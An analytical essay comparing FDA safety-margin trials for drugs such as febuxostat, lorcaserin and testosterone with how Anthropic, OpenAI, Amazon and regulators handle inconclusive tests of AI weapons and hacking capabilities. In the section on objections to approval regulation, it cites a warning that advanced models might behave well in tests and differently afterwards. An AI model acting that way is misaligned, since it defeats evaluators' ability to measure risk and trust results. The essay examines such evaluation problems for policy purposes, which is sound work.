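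The result was worse in patients who did not yet need dialysis. The FDA had set a margin of 1.25 and the EMA one of 1.3, and the pooled trials failed to exclude either. *Safety Endpoints With Vadadustat Versus Darbepoetin Alfa in Patients With Non–Dialysis-Dependent CKD* examined whether geography could explain this, and reported a hazard ratio of 1.06 (0.87 to 1.29) in the United States and 1.30 (1.05 to 1.62) elsewhere.

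The regional explanation is weak because chance would produce a gap that wide about one time in six even if the true ratio were the same everywhere. The American result on its own would still fail the FDA's margin, although it would just pass the European one. American dialysis patients, by contrast, had 265 events on vadadustat and 269 on darbepoetin, a ratio of 1.00 (0.84 to 1.18), according to *Safety and Efficacy of Vadadustat for the Treatment of CKD-Related Anemia*.

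The FDA turned the drug down in 2022, then approved it in 2024 for dialysis patients only. The sponsor had excluded the risk margin for those patients but not for patients not on dialysis. This is about as close as any of these cases comes to what the rule's designers would have wanted.

### Febuxostat passed, but more patients died

Febuxostat lowers uric acid in people with gout. In its early trials, patients taking it had slightly more cardiovascular events than patients on allopurinol, the standard drug, so the FDA required a larger comparison. The CARES trial enrolled 6,190 patients who had both gout and cardiovascular disease. Its main endpoint was MACE plus urgent procedures to reopen an artery.

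Febuxostat passed comfortably, with 335 events against 321. But the parts of the endpoint went in opposite directions:

| Outcome | Febuxostat | Allopurinol | Hazard ratio (interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiovascular death | 134 | 100 | 1.34 (1.03 to 1.73) |
| Nonfatal heart attack | 111 | 118 | 0.93 (0.72 to 1.21) |
| Nonfatal stroke | 71 | 70 | 1.01 (0.73 to 1.41) |
| Urgent artery procedure | 49 | 56 | 0.86 (0.59 to 1.26) |
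| Death from any cause | 243 | 199 | 1.22 (1.01 to 1.47) |

In the composite outcome, slightly fewer heart attacks and procedures offset much of the excess in deaths. With ordinary three-component MACE, the ratio would have been 1.09 and its upper bound 1.28, just under the margin.

Under the plan, the investigators would stop the trial as soon as an interim analysis excluded the 1.3 margin. The analysis of April 2016 did so, before the excess was clear, but the monitoring board recommended continuing because the results for deaths differed between the intention-to-treat and on-treatment analyses.

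The FDA added a boxed warning about the higher risk of death, according to *Increased risk of cardiovascular events and death in the initial phase*. The evidence behind that warning was incomplete. More than half of the patients stopped taking their assigned drug, and 45% did not complete all their visits. A search company later found 199 deaths beyond the 442 in the main analysis.

FAST, a separate study that European regulators had asked for, had a different result. It enrolled 6,128 patients in Britain, Denmark and Sweden who were already taking allopurinol and assigned half of them to switch to febuxostat. There were 222 deaths on febuxostat and 263 on allopurinol. Cardiovascular deaths were almost equal, at 117 and 122, a ratio of 0.96 (0.74 to 1.23).

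FAST has more complete data on deaths than CARES. Only about 6% of patients withdrew from all follow-up, and the investigators checked most of the others against national hospital and death records. But FAST was open-label, and only a third of its patients had cardiovascular disease, while all of those in CARES did. Averaging the two trials' results for cardiovascular death gives a ratio of about 1.13, with an upper bound near 1.36. The combined result neither shows that febuxostat causes deaths nor excludes a 30% increase in cardiovascular deaths.

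Health records from ordinary practice have not settled the question. *Urate-lowering therapy in cardiovascular pharmacotherapy* cites an Austrian study of 28,068 patients in which allopurinol users had 42% fewer events than febuxostat users. Febuxostat users therefore had about 70% more events than allopurinol users, an increase that both randomized trials exclude on their main endpoints. Doctors often reserve febuxostat for patients who cannot take allopurinol, so the Austrian groups probably differed before treatment began.

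### Worries the trials removed

Long-acting beta-agonists are inhaled drugs that keep the airways open for hours. In the 1990s the FDA asked for a large safety trial of one of them, salmeterol. Enrolment began in 1996 and stopped in 2003 because of excess asthma deaths, according to *Loss of Asthma Control in Pediatric Patients after Discontinuation of Long-Acting Beta-Agonists*. *Long-acting beta-agonists plus inhaled corticosteroids safety* describes the increase as fourfold.

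In 2010 the FDA told doctors not to use these drugs without an inhaled steroid. Nobody knew whether adding the steroid removed the danger. Most meta-analyses found no extra hospital admissions or deaths with the combination, but one found an increase in catastrophic asthma events.

The FDA ordered the manufacturers to run trials comparing a combination inhaler with the steroid alone. The trials counted asthma-related deaths, hospital admissions and intubations, and used a risk margin of 2.0 for adults and teenagers. Across four trials with about 36,000 patients, 119 patients on the combination had an event, compared with 108 on the steroid alone. In December 2017 the FDA removed the boxed warning from the combination inhalers.

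The dispute began over asthma deaths, but almost all the events in these trials were hospital admissions. Only two patients died of asthma, both on the combination. A drug that raised deaths but not admissions could have passed. The trials did show that such deaths are very rare when patients also take a steroid.

Small trials and studies of medical records had produced conflicting results on testosterone's heart risk, so in 2015 the FDA required the manufacturers to run a well-designed trial. *Cardiovascular Safety of Testosterone Replacement Therapy* (Lincoff, Bhasin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results of that trial, called TRAVERSE. It enrolled 5,246 men aged 45 to 80 who had low testosterone and either cardiovascular disease or several risk factors for it, and assigned them to a testosterone gel or a placebo gel.

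There were 182 events on testosterone and 190 on placebo, and the upper confidence bound was 1.17, below the margin of 1.5. About 61% of the men stopped treatment, and on average the men used the gel for only about two thirds of the planned time. If any extra risk ended when they stopped, the bound for continuous use would be about 1.25, still below the margin.

The planners had also prepared for this problem by aiming for a larger trial than the main analysis needed. They calculated that 256 events would be enough for that analysis, but wanted enough events for a second analysis that excluded those more than a year after the last dose. The second analysis had 306 events and an upper bound of 1.27.

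Men on testosterone also had more atrial fibrillation (an irregular heartbeat), acute kidney injury and clots in the lungs, and MDedge reports an unexpected 43% increase in fractures. The investigators used a gel to keep testosterone in the normal range, and *Testosterone replacement therapy and cardiovascular safety in older men* notes that a gel avoids the sharp peaks that follow injections. The trial's result is therefore weaker evidence about injections or high doses. In 2025 the FDA nonetheless removed the language about heart attacks and strokes from the boxed warnings of all testosterone products, but it strengthened the warnings about blood pressure.

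### Weight-loss drugs

Weight-loss drugs were an obvious place to extend the diabetes rule, because several had left the market after harming the heart or mental health. In March 2012 an FDA panel voted 17 to 6 to require sponsors to assess cardiovascular risk even for drugs with no warning sign. In Vivo's *The Inevitable Outcome* reports that William Hiatt, a cardiologist at the University of Colorado, objected to applying the requirement to drugs without a clear warning sign.

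Lorcaserin, an appetite suppressant, had the fullest test. *Cardiovascular Safety of Lorcaserin in Overweight or Obese Patients* (Bohula, Wiviott and colleagues, 2018) reports a trial of 12,000 patients in which the FDA margin was 1.4, the same as the final margin in LIGHT. The investigators tested the margin at an interim analysis, after 242 events on the drug and 241 on placebo, then continued the trial to see whether the drug protected the heart. They found no protection, with a final ratio of 0.99 (0.85 to 1.14) for MACE and 0.97 (0.87 to 1.07) for a broader endpoint that added heart failure, unstable angina and artery procedures.

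Lorcaserin had passed, but in February 2020 its maker, Eisai, withdrew it at the FDA's request because the same trial had recorded cancer in more patients on the drug (462) than on placebo (423). The ratio is about 1.09, with a confidence interval from roughly 0.96 to 1.24. The increase was not statistically significant, and because the upper bound is below 1.3, the drug would have met a 1.3 margin for cancer. The FDA judged that the possible harm outweighed the modest benefit. Patients on lorcaserin had lost 2.8 kg more than those on placebo after a year, and 1.9 kg more after 40 months.

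The FDA published a new draft guidance on weight-loss drugs in January 2025. Since then, the agency has treated orforglipron and the semaglutide pill differently, which suggests that it decides case by case whether to require an outcome trial.

Panels have also declined to ask for outcome trials. In June 2014, most members of an FDA advisory panel opposed requiring them for drugs that treat constipation caused by opioid painkillers. They did so even though, in a long study of one of these drugs, alvimopan, more patients had heart attacks on the drug than on placebo. Later that year, the FDA approved another of the drugs, naloxegol, and asked its maker for an observational study instead.

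### What set the margins, and who paid

Regulators seem to have chosen these margins largely by precedent. FAST's investigators report taking 1.3 from earlier guidance and from trials of diabetes drugs and celecoxib, and the EMA approved it. Feasibility must also have mattered. With two patients on tofacitinib for every one on the comparator, a 1.3 margin would have required almost 700 events, and the trial recorded 135 over six years.

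The next table converts each margin into a rough number of extra events, using the event rate in that trial's comparison group.

| Trial | Margin | Events per 1,000 patient-years on the comparator | Extra events the margin permits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tofacitinib | 1.8 | 6 | 5 |
| Febuxostat (FAST) | 1.3 | 21 | 6 |
| Lorcaserin | 1.4 | 21 | 8 |
| Febuxostat (CARES) | 1.3 | 40 | 12 |
| Asthma combinations | 2.0 | 12 | 12 |
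| Testosterone | 1.5 | 27 | 13 |

Tofacitinib had the loosest cardiovascular margin but the smallest permitted harm. The stricter margin of 1.3 in CARES allowed more than twice as many extra events as tofacitinib's because the patients were much sicker. The asthma events are mostly hospital admissions, which are less serious than heart attacks. These margins don't follow a consistent policy on how much harm is tolerable.

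Drug companies paid for all the trials in the table, but the arrangements varied. A group of testosterone manufacturers led by AbbVie shared the cost of TRAVERSE, according to Cleveland Clinic's *TRAVERSE study supports cardiovascular safety of testosterone therapy when used as indicated*. Sharing one trial suits an old drug that many companies sell and none has much reason to study. Three companies funded FAST, but the University of Dundee ran it, posted the pills to patients and relied on health records to find events. Patient follow-up was far more complete in FAST than in CARES.

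### When the test is worth its cost

The tofacitinib trial offers the clearest return. The investigators estimated that treating 113 patients with tofacitinib instead of a TNF inhibitor for five years would cause one extra MACE, and treating 55 would cause one extra cancer. If the warnings moved 100,000 such patients to the older drugs for five years, they would prevent about 900 MACE and 1,800 cancers. At $300 million, the trial would have cost about $110,000 per event prevented. The MACE estimate is uncertain, but the trial would be worth its cost even if the effect on MACE were half as large.

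A trial that excludes the risk margin can also be worth its cost when it settles a question already affecting treatment. The asthma drugs and testosterone had carried boxed warnings for years, and further small studies were unlikely to resolve either dispute.

Some of the money spent on a trial is wasted if the margin covers the wrong outcome. A regulator worried about febuxostat's effect on survival needed a trial with enough deaths and reliable records of who had died, more than another comparison of combined events. When a cheap measurement can stand in for the harm, as the QT interval does for fatal heart rhythms, a regulator can require the test for almost every drug.

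## Who carries the uncertainty in AI safety decisions today

FDA guidance sets out what happens when a drug's safety trial is inconclusive, but no agency provides similar guidance for AI. The companies that build the most capable models, often called frontier models, test them for dangerous abilities and compare the results with capability thresholds, which are levels of ability at which a company has said it will add safeguards or hold back. The companies write most of these thresholds themselves and decide what to do when a test is inconclusive.

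### Anthropic's default for an unclear result

The clearest written answer is in the *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) from Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. A model reaches the policy's main weapons threshold, CBRN-3, if it can significantly help people with basic technical training to make or obtain a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon and use it. A model below the threshold needs the company's baseline protections, AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), while one that reaches it needs ASL-3, which adds stronger barriers to misuse and theft.

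To keep a new model at ASL-2 after full testing, Anthropic had to do four things:

- identify the most likely ways that someone could misuse the model to cause a catastrophe
- run tests that gave strong evidence that the model lacked the necessary skills
- show that researchers with an attacker's realistic resources could not get useful results from it, even with its safety training removed
- forecast informally whether further work would improve the results before the next round of tests

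If Anthropic could not do this, it promised to "act as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold." A margin test has the same default. The promise applied only to models that qualified for full testing, which Anthropic required after a roughly fourfold gain in "effective compute" (which combines computing power and better algorithms) or six months of other improvements.

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its stronger ASL-3 protections, although it had not determined that the model had crossed the CBRN-3 threshold. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) reports that the model did clearly better than its predecessor on some stand-in tests for weapons-related tasks, and that some outside testers found it different in kind from anything they had tested before. The company "could not rule out the need" for ASL-3 and kept testing the model.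 The accompanying announcement, *Activating ASL-3 protections*, adds that Anthropic might remove the protections if the model turned out to be below the threshold.

Anthropic did rule out the next threshold, CBRN-4, which concerns substantial help to a state weapons program. Claude Opus 4 was therefore much like a diabetes drug with an upper bound between 1.3 and 1.8. Like patients on such a drug, Anthropic's customers got the product while its status was uncertain, but with extra safeguards. Anthropic paid for the extra computing, and customers put up with filters that sometimes block legitimate requests.

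The post *Anthropic is quietly backpedalling on its safety commitments* objects that Anthropic promised in 2023 to define ASL-4 before it reached ASL-3, but had not done so. A company spokesperson replied that a 2024 revision had replaced that version of the policy. The objection doesn't undermine the finding on Claude Opus 4, because the policy did define the CBRN-4 capability, though it had not yet described the safeguards. If Anthropic had been unable to rule out CBRN-4 as well, it would have had to treat the model as having crossed that threshold, with no published standard for what to do.

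### Standards of proof without numbers

The FDA defined its standard of proof numerically, whereas Anthropic used phrases such as "sufficiently far below", "compelling case" and "strong evidence" for its capability assessment, without probabilities. Its chief executive and its Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of the policy, judged whether the evidence was good enough. They then had to share their decision with the board, but nobody outside the company had to agree.

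The nearest equivalent to a risk margin in AI safety is an internal cut-off. In a discussion under the post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a commenter writing for the company explains that staff use "yellow line" for the test score past which they can no longer rule out that a model has reached the real threshold, the "red line". Such a score could work like the 10-millisecond limit on QT prolongation, but a model's test score is a much less certain guide to what a person could do with its help than QT prolongation is to fatal heart rhythms. The post's author accuses Anthropic of having treated an earlier threshold as only a yellow line, which the commenter calls a difference in terminology. Such disputes are hard to settle when the company sets both lines.

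### The 2026 rewrite

Anthropic replaced this policy in February 2026. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (July 2026) distinguishes what the company plans to do regardless of its competitors from what it recommends for the whole industry. Under the recommendations, a developer whose model could help people make known chemical or biological weapons should make a "strong argument" that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. Anthropic expects to meet this standard itself, but says of the recommendations in general that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

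The new thresholds also treat doubt differently. One applies once it is plausible that AI systems could sabotage their developer's work. Another covers AI that automates research, and Anthropic will consider it met if it determines that its models could replace all its research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or that AI progress has dramatically accelerated for reasons that probably involve automation. If the evidence were inconclusive, a developer would have to argue for safety under the first threshold but not under the second.

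Anthropic's main reason for the change is that if one developer pauses while others continue, the least careful companies set the pace. It would still delay development if it had a highly capable model, or would soon have one, and had clear evidence that no competitor was close. The delay would last until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained. The diabetes rule largely avoided the problem of competition because it applied to every sponsor of a new drug, so a company that ran a long trial did not lose ground to a rival that skipped one.

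According to the newsletter article *Anthropic revises AI safety policy with risk reports*, Anthropic also found that thresholds had not given the industry the clear signal it had hoped for, partly because of a "zone of ambiguity". In a footnote to its 2025 policy, the company had already warned that for a long period it might be unable to rule out the risk even though its models were not demonstrably close to a threshold.

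Anthropic now publishes a risk report every three to six months. Outside experts must review a report if it covers a model past the automated-research threshold and leaves out important information. The reviewers can publish their disagreements, as an FDA advisory panel can, but they can't stop a release.

### OpenAI and the Critical threshold

OpenAI faced a similar decision in August 2026. In its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI promises not to deploy its most dangerous models until it has built safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. Its higher threshold for hacking, called Critical, covers a model that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems from a general instruction.

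On August 7, OpenAI said in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" critical cyber capabilities in Astra, a model it had not yet released. It paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements and began monitoring every use in which the model acted on its own, including in training and testing. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that development would slow until the safeguards were in place, as OpenAI's framework requires.

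For 25 days, OpenAI was unsure whether its model met the Critical threshold. On August 18, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred to "preliminary evidence". On September 1, *Path to Astra* (2026) said the company now believed the model met the threshold. Two days later, OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the model's release with stronger protections. If OpenAI had waited for firm evidence, it would have worked on a Critical model under weaker controls for more than three weeks. This is one case, but it supports treating doubt as a reason for caution.

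The August 7 announcement doesn't include a test score, a confidence interval or a probability, so readers cannot tell whether OpenAI put the chance that Astra was Critical at 10% or 60%, or how far below that level its previous models were. The post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a similar complaint about the safeguards against misuse, saying it is "very unclear what level of assurance would suffice". It also notes that OpenAI's lower threshold for biological and chemical weapons does not specify whether the model must enable 0.01% of novices or all of them.

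OpenAI's doubt also arose because Astra had done unusually well on internal tests. Its decision therefore resembles the FDA's 2020 draft, under which a worrying result can lead to a trial, more than the universal 2008 rule. A developer that ran fewer or easier tests might never have had the doubt. Anthropic's 2025 policy guarded against this better, because a developer with weak tests could not have shown that its model was below the threshold.

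### Amazon's test for uplift

Amazon took the opposite approach with a model it had not yet released. In *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026) measured uplift, which is how much better people do a task with an AI model than with ordinary tools alone. They recruited 527 people with limited scientific training, and each completed a written planning exercise in one of four weapons domains.

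The first group used only public tools such as a search engine. The second had the model from the start. The third worked without the model on the first day and used it to revise their plans on the second. Experts who did not know which plans had involved the model scored them on several measures. This let the team compare new plans written with and without the model, and the third group's plans before and after revision.

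Gupta and colleagues counted uplift as material only if at least one measure met both of these conditions in both comparisons:

1. The increase was statistically significant at the 5% level after a Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% among all the tests. With 20 tests, for example, each would need a P-value below 0.0025.
2. The increase was at least 10% of the measure's range, or 10 points on a scale from 0 to 100.

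They also set three supporting criteria, such as how often experts rated the model's instructions as expert-level. They would declare that a model had exceeded the threshold overall only if it met all three and the test for material uplift.

These conditions amount to the ordinary test for harm with a minimum effect size added. Each condition reduces the chance of a false alarm, but together they make a real effect easier to miss. If two independent comparisons each had an 80% chance of detecting it, both would detect it only 64% of the time. If a study is small or the experts' scores vary widely, nothing reaches significance and the model passes.

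The model showed material uplift in one of the four domains. In another, the improvement in revised plans came close to the threshold. For the three domains without a finding, the decision rule can't distinguish a small effect from a study too imprecise to detect a larger one. A margin test could use the same 10% figure but would require the upper confidence bound on the increase to be below it, so an imprecise study would fail the test.

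Gupta and colleagues also cite an earlier RAND experiment in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without a language model. It found no statistically significant difference (P = 0.64), but that result gives little indication of how large an effect such a small study could have missed.

The Amazon team's advice is more cautious than its decision rule. The team recommends safeguards and retesting before broad release in any domain where a model shows material uplift or exceeds a supporting criterion. Experts rated between 19% and 69% of the model-assisted work as expert-level or better, above the 10% criterion in all four domains, so the advice, taken literally, covers every domain. The team reports that it added safeguards where results met or approached the threshold for material uplift, and that the model no longer exceeded the thresholds when retested. But a smaller retest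 is easier to pass under the decision rule, which gives developers the same incentive to run small tests that drug companies once had to run small trials.

### What the law asks for

The European Union has gone furthest in making its rules account for uncertainty. Its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers that sign its safety chapter must decide in advance what level of each serious risk is acceptable, and leave a safety margin when they judge a model against that level. The margin must allow for improvements in the model after testing, tests that fail to bring out its full abilities, and safeguards that people defeat.

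This safety margin is a buffer before the limit, whereas the FDA's risk margin is the limit itself. A developer that considered a test score of 60 dangerous might act at 50. The Code lets the developer choose the size of the buffer but requires it to justify the choice, and sets no confidence level. A developer with weak tests should leave a wider buffer, but how much wider is a matter of judgement.

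American state laws focus mainly on disclosure. California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents, and New York's RAISE Act is similar, but developers still choose their own thresholds. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document showing how its practices align with the California law and the EU Code, while keeping its own framework as the foundation.

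President Biden's 2023 executive order required developers of the most powerful models to report certain test results to the government. President Trump revoked it in January 2025. No federal agency has a duty to refuse an AI model when the safety evidence is insufficient, as the FDA does for drugs, so a developer can generally release a model it has barely tested.

### An FDA for AI

Some researchers and politicians want the law to put the burden on developers. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor and frequent critic of the AI industry, urged Congress in 2023 to create an "FDA-like regulatory regime" for AI. Others have proposed licences for developing or releasing models, or for running large data centres. In 2024 Akash Wasil and colleagues proposed "affirmative safety", under which developers would have to present evidence that they were keeping risks below limits set by a regulator, as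 drug companies had to under the diabetes rule.

*An FDA for AI?* (Carpenter and Ezell, 2024) examines how well the drug model would transfer to AI. It defines approval regulation as mandatory testing combined with a regulator's power to block a product, and argues that each part strengthens the other. Companies test to the regulator's standard because approval depends on it, and a company with more products in development has a reason to keep the regulator's trust.

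Their analysis identifies several conditions that help this system work for drugs:

| Condition | Drugs | Frontier AI |
|---|---|---|
| The product is clearly defined | A specific molecule | Developers and customers modify models, which can change the risk |
| The regulator knows the companies | Sponsors register and apply | A few large developers are well known, but many smaller firms adapt and deploy models |
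| Tests can measure the harm | Often known, with usable event rates | Some harms have never happened, so there is no rate to estimate |
| The regulator can see the tests | Sponsors register trials and submit data | Developers share little and document their tests unevenly |
| Companies cannot easily avoid the rules | Doctors, insurers and police make secret sales difficult | Large training runs need computing power that suppliers could monitor, but foreign developers may be out of reach |

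Approval at release may also come too late for AI, because someone could steal an unreleased model, whereas a failed drug can sit on a shelf without hurting anyone. Carpenter and Ezell therefore ask whether some development should need approval too. Weeks before releasing Astra, OpenAI decided that it needed tighter controls on the model, which supports their concern.

The two main obstacles Carpenter and Ezell see are enforcing the rules and the mismatch between AI testing and a system built on large samples and well-defined risks. The mismatch now looks somewhat less serious for weapons uplift, since Amazon compared hundreds of people with and without a model. But its experts scored written plans, which are a stand-in for what people could do in practice. The mismatch remains severe for harms such as sabotage by an AI system.

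### Objections to putting the burden on developers

Requiring approval would delay useful products. This objection is strong in computer security, where OpenAI argues that capable models should help defenders find flaws before attackers do. Patients faced a similar delay when the FDA held up diabetes drugs. The harm from delay depends on how long the evidence takes to collect. A cardiovascular trial takes years, whereas Anthropic's 2025 policy aimed to finish testing and reach a decision within about a month. A large study of human participants would probably take longer than a month, so a regulator would have reason to require one only for the most serious harms.

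Some critics, many of them libertarian, would rely on self-regulation and lawsuits instead of approval. Carpenter and Ezell reply that medicine already uses both approval and liability. Liability is also a weak deterrent for the worst harms, because a company can't pay out more than it is worth.

A more fundamental objection is that nobody can yet prove a model safe. This counts against any law that demanded such proof, but the diabetes rule only asked sponsors to put an upper bound on one kind of harm. A developer could likewise bound one kind of uplift without claiming that its model was safe in every way. Such a bound doesn't rule out other harms. Lorcaserin met its heart margin but left the market over cancer.

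AI testing has a further difficulty that drug trials don't. A drug has the same effect in or out of a trial, but Carpenter and Ezell warn that training may lead advanced models to behave well in tests and differently afterwards. This would make the models look safer than they are, as missed doses do for a drug in a trial, and a larger sample would not correct the bias.

Even the FDA has trouble collecting evidence after it approves a product. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs approved in 2008, in which companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to run further studies (31%) after five years. Approving an AI model on the promise of later studies would be riskier if its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make it work, because the developer cannot take back the copies.

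Carpenter and Ezell suggest building up to approval gradually, by learning from lighter rules such as reporting requirements. Drug regulation developed this way. Under a 1906 law the federal government could act only against drugs already on sale. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and sponsors did not have to prove effectiveness until 1962. The main weakness of this route for AI, which Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge, is that a catastrophe could happen before regulators had learned enough to prevent it.

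## Applying a margin test to an AI model

Applying the FDA's method to an AI model requires running a randomized trial in which only some people have the model, then putting an upper bound on how much it helped them. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind in a physical laboratory. Between June and August 2025, 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, had 39 four-hour sessions to work on five tasks with harmless materials. A random half had only the ordinary internet, while the rest could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the filters that block dangerous requests turned off.

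The main outcome was whether a person completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with AI did (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). In a margin test, these successes correspond to heart attacks in a diabetes trial, because they are the events whose rate the product must not raise by too much.

### What the two tests conclude

The ordinary test finds no significant difference (P = 0.76). The success rate with AI was 0.79 times the rate without it, so the data don't suggest uplift on the main outcome.

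A margin test uses the upper bound of the confidence interval, which runs from 0.24 to 2.62. The simpler logarithmic formula for a ratio of two success rates gives an upper bound of about 2.8, and the choice of formula matters with only nine successes. Either way, the trial excludes a threefold uplift but not a doubling. A developer that had to meet the FDA's 1.8 limit would fail, even though its product did slightly worse than the internet.

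Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model that pools all five tasks and allows for differences in skill between participants. It estimates that AI multiplies success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% credible interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This means the true value has a 95% probability of being in that range, if the model's assumptions hold. The table compares the two analyses. The values in its last column are approximate because they are calculated from the published interval by assuming a bell curve on the logarithmic scale.

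| Limit on uplift | Do the nine successes exclude it? | Chance that true uplift is higher, under the pooled model |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | No | 58% |
| 1.8 | No | 21% |
| 2 | No | 13% |
| 3 | Yes | 1% |
| 5 | Yes | Under 0.1% |

The pooled model probably gives a better estimate of the true effect than the nine successes, since it uses much more of the data. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the investigators tracked. But the investigators built the model after seeing the results, so a regulator would treat it only as supporting evidence. Its figure of 1.42 also describes a typical single task, not completing all three core tasks.

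A limit on the ratio of success rates is a meaningful test only where success is uncommon without AI. On the only core task that most people completed, 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, a ratio of 1.25 with an interval from 0.97 to 1.62. The interval excludes 1.8, but with 55.3% succeeding without AI, the ratio could have reached only 1.81 even if everyone with AI had succeeded.

An absolute limit has the opposite problem, because the same number of percentage points is a larger relative increase when the baseline rate is lower. The difference in the main outcome was −1.4 percentage points, with an interval from −9.9 to 6.9, so the trial would exclude an increase of 10 points. The investigators expected 18.8% of the internet group to succeed when they planned the trial, and a rate 10 points higher would have been about 1.5 times as large. At the lower rate they observed, adding 10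 points gives a rate about 2.5 times as large.

### How many people a trial would need

The formula for the number of events a drug trial needs also works approximately here if successes replace heart attacks. The next table shows how large a trial must be, counting both groups, for a model with no uplift to have a 90% chance of passing.

| Uplift to exclude | Successes needed | Participants if 6% succeed | Participants if 1% succeed |
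|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 17 | 280 | 1,700 |
| 3 | 35 | 580 | 3,500 |
| 1.8 | 122 | 2,000 | 12,200 |
| 1.3 | 611 | 10,200 | 61,100 |

The first row is the roughest, because the formula is unreliable with so few successes.

If AI does help a little, the trial needs to be larger. With a true uplift of 1.42, a trial of 2,000 people would have only about a one in four chance of excluding 1.8, and a good chance of passing would require about 10,000 people.

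Laboratory space for a trial of 2,000 people would be harder to find than money. A site that handles 150 people every eight weeks would need about two years. Each participant in Hong's trial had 156 hours of laboratory time, so at an assumed $30 an hour, pay for 2,000 people would come to about $9 million, a small fraction of what a diabetes outcome trial costs.

The trial was planned to have 90% power with 150 people if AI raised the success rate from 18.8% to 40.4%, as pilot simulations had suggested. Subject experts and skilled forecasters gave lower figures, 12% and 27%, but these were also much too high. At the actual success rates, the trial had about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Cardiology trials also tend to record fewer events than planned, though the shortfall is seldom as large as two thirds.

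Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) think this approach is a mistake. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, they ran a pilot with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory and concluded that formal hypothesis testing does not make sense for uplift studies, because people vary too much and success is too hard to measure. They would prefer detailed observation of how people use the model and where they get stuck. In the pilot, three of five people with AI finished at the first attempt, against one of five without. The ratio is 3, but the interval runs from roughly 0.45 to 20, which shows why they gave up on significance.

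Their advice is good for a pilot, and more work of that kind might have helped Hong's planners make better guesses. It has a serious gap as a basis for a release decision, because a developer cannot fail a descriptive study. Also, random assignment was invented to handle variation between people, though it requires a larger sample. Romero-Severson and colleagues recommend choosing a task that almost nobody can complete without AI, so that any uplift stands out. That suits a study looking for uplift, but the last column of the table shows the disadvantage for a study that has to exclude it.

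### How much uplift is too much

There is no agreed figure for the margin. Anthropic's 2025 policy set no ratio. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) proposes an uplift ratio, which is performance with AI divided by performance without it. It recommends that investigators plan each study to have at least a 95% chance of detecting the smallest ratio that would be a safety concern, for example 5.

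A fivefold margin is a loose standard. At a 6% baseline, a fivefold uplift means that 30% of novices succeed. Roughly 140 people are enough to detect that with 95% power, so Hong's trial was big enough, but it could not distinguish no uplift from a doubling.

Anthropic seems to have acted on much smaller ratios. Vaccaro and colleagues list the company's published results on a planning exercise, which include 1.7 for Claude Sonnet 4 and 2.5 for Claude Opus 4. The ratio for Claude Opus 4 is the highest in the list, and Anthropic released that model under its stronger protections, although other tests also influenced that decision. The list has no confidence intervals and, for these trials, no sample sizes, so a reader cannot tell whether 2.5 comes with an upper bound of 3 or 8. It also gives two ratios for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 2.1 from that model's system card and 1.5 from a later card, and noise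 of that size would matter a great deal with a limit of 1.8.

The most useful part of the proposal concerns studies that find no statistically significant effect. Vaccaro and colleagues say that such a result should be followed by an equivalence test before anyone claims safety. This consists of two one-sided tests, one to show that the effect is below an upper limit and the other to show that it is above a lower one. The first is the FDA's margin test. The second would show that AI does not make people much worse at the task, which has no bearing on safety. An equivalence test at the usual 5% level also lets a product exactly at the limit pass 5% of the time, twice the rate in the diabetes rule.

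The ratio cannot be calculated if nobody succeeds without AI, because the denominator is zero. Vaccaro and colleagues treat an infinite ratio as a sign of a new capability that deserves the highest scrutiny, but in a small trial this sign would often be false. For example, if the model adds nothing and 1% of people would succeed with or without it, a trial with 76 or 77 people in each group has about a one in four chance that somebody succeeds with AI and nobody does without it. A regulator would also need an absolute limit, or a much larger control group.

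### Tests in which nothing goes wrong

Developers also run a test that takes less work. They send a model hundreds of dangerous requests, count the harmful answers and hope to find none. This test has no control group, so the confidence bound applies to the failure rate itself.

If a model gives a harmful answer at rate p, the chance of seeing none in n independent tries is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% and solving for p gives an upper bound of about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. A developer needs 299 clean trials to exclude a rate of 1%, and 2,995 to exclude a rate of 0.1%. At the 2.5% error rate that the FDA uses for its margins, the bound is about 3.7/n, and excluding a rate of 1% takes 368 clean trials.

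*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (Kaur, 2026) works out when such tests stop being informative. It considers two models, one with twice the failure rate of the other, and asks how strongly a clean result suggests that the tested model is the safer one. A clean result is strong evidence when failures are common, because the worse model would probably have failed at least once, but it hardly distinguishes the models when failures are so rare that both would almost certainly produce one. Kaur proves that for any fixed number of independent trials, there is a failure rate below which a clean result cannot shift the odds by a given factor. With 100,000 trials and a factor of two, that rate is about 1.4 in 100,000.

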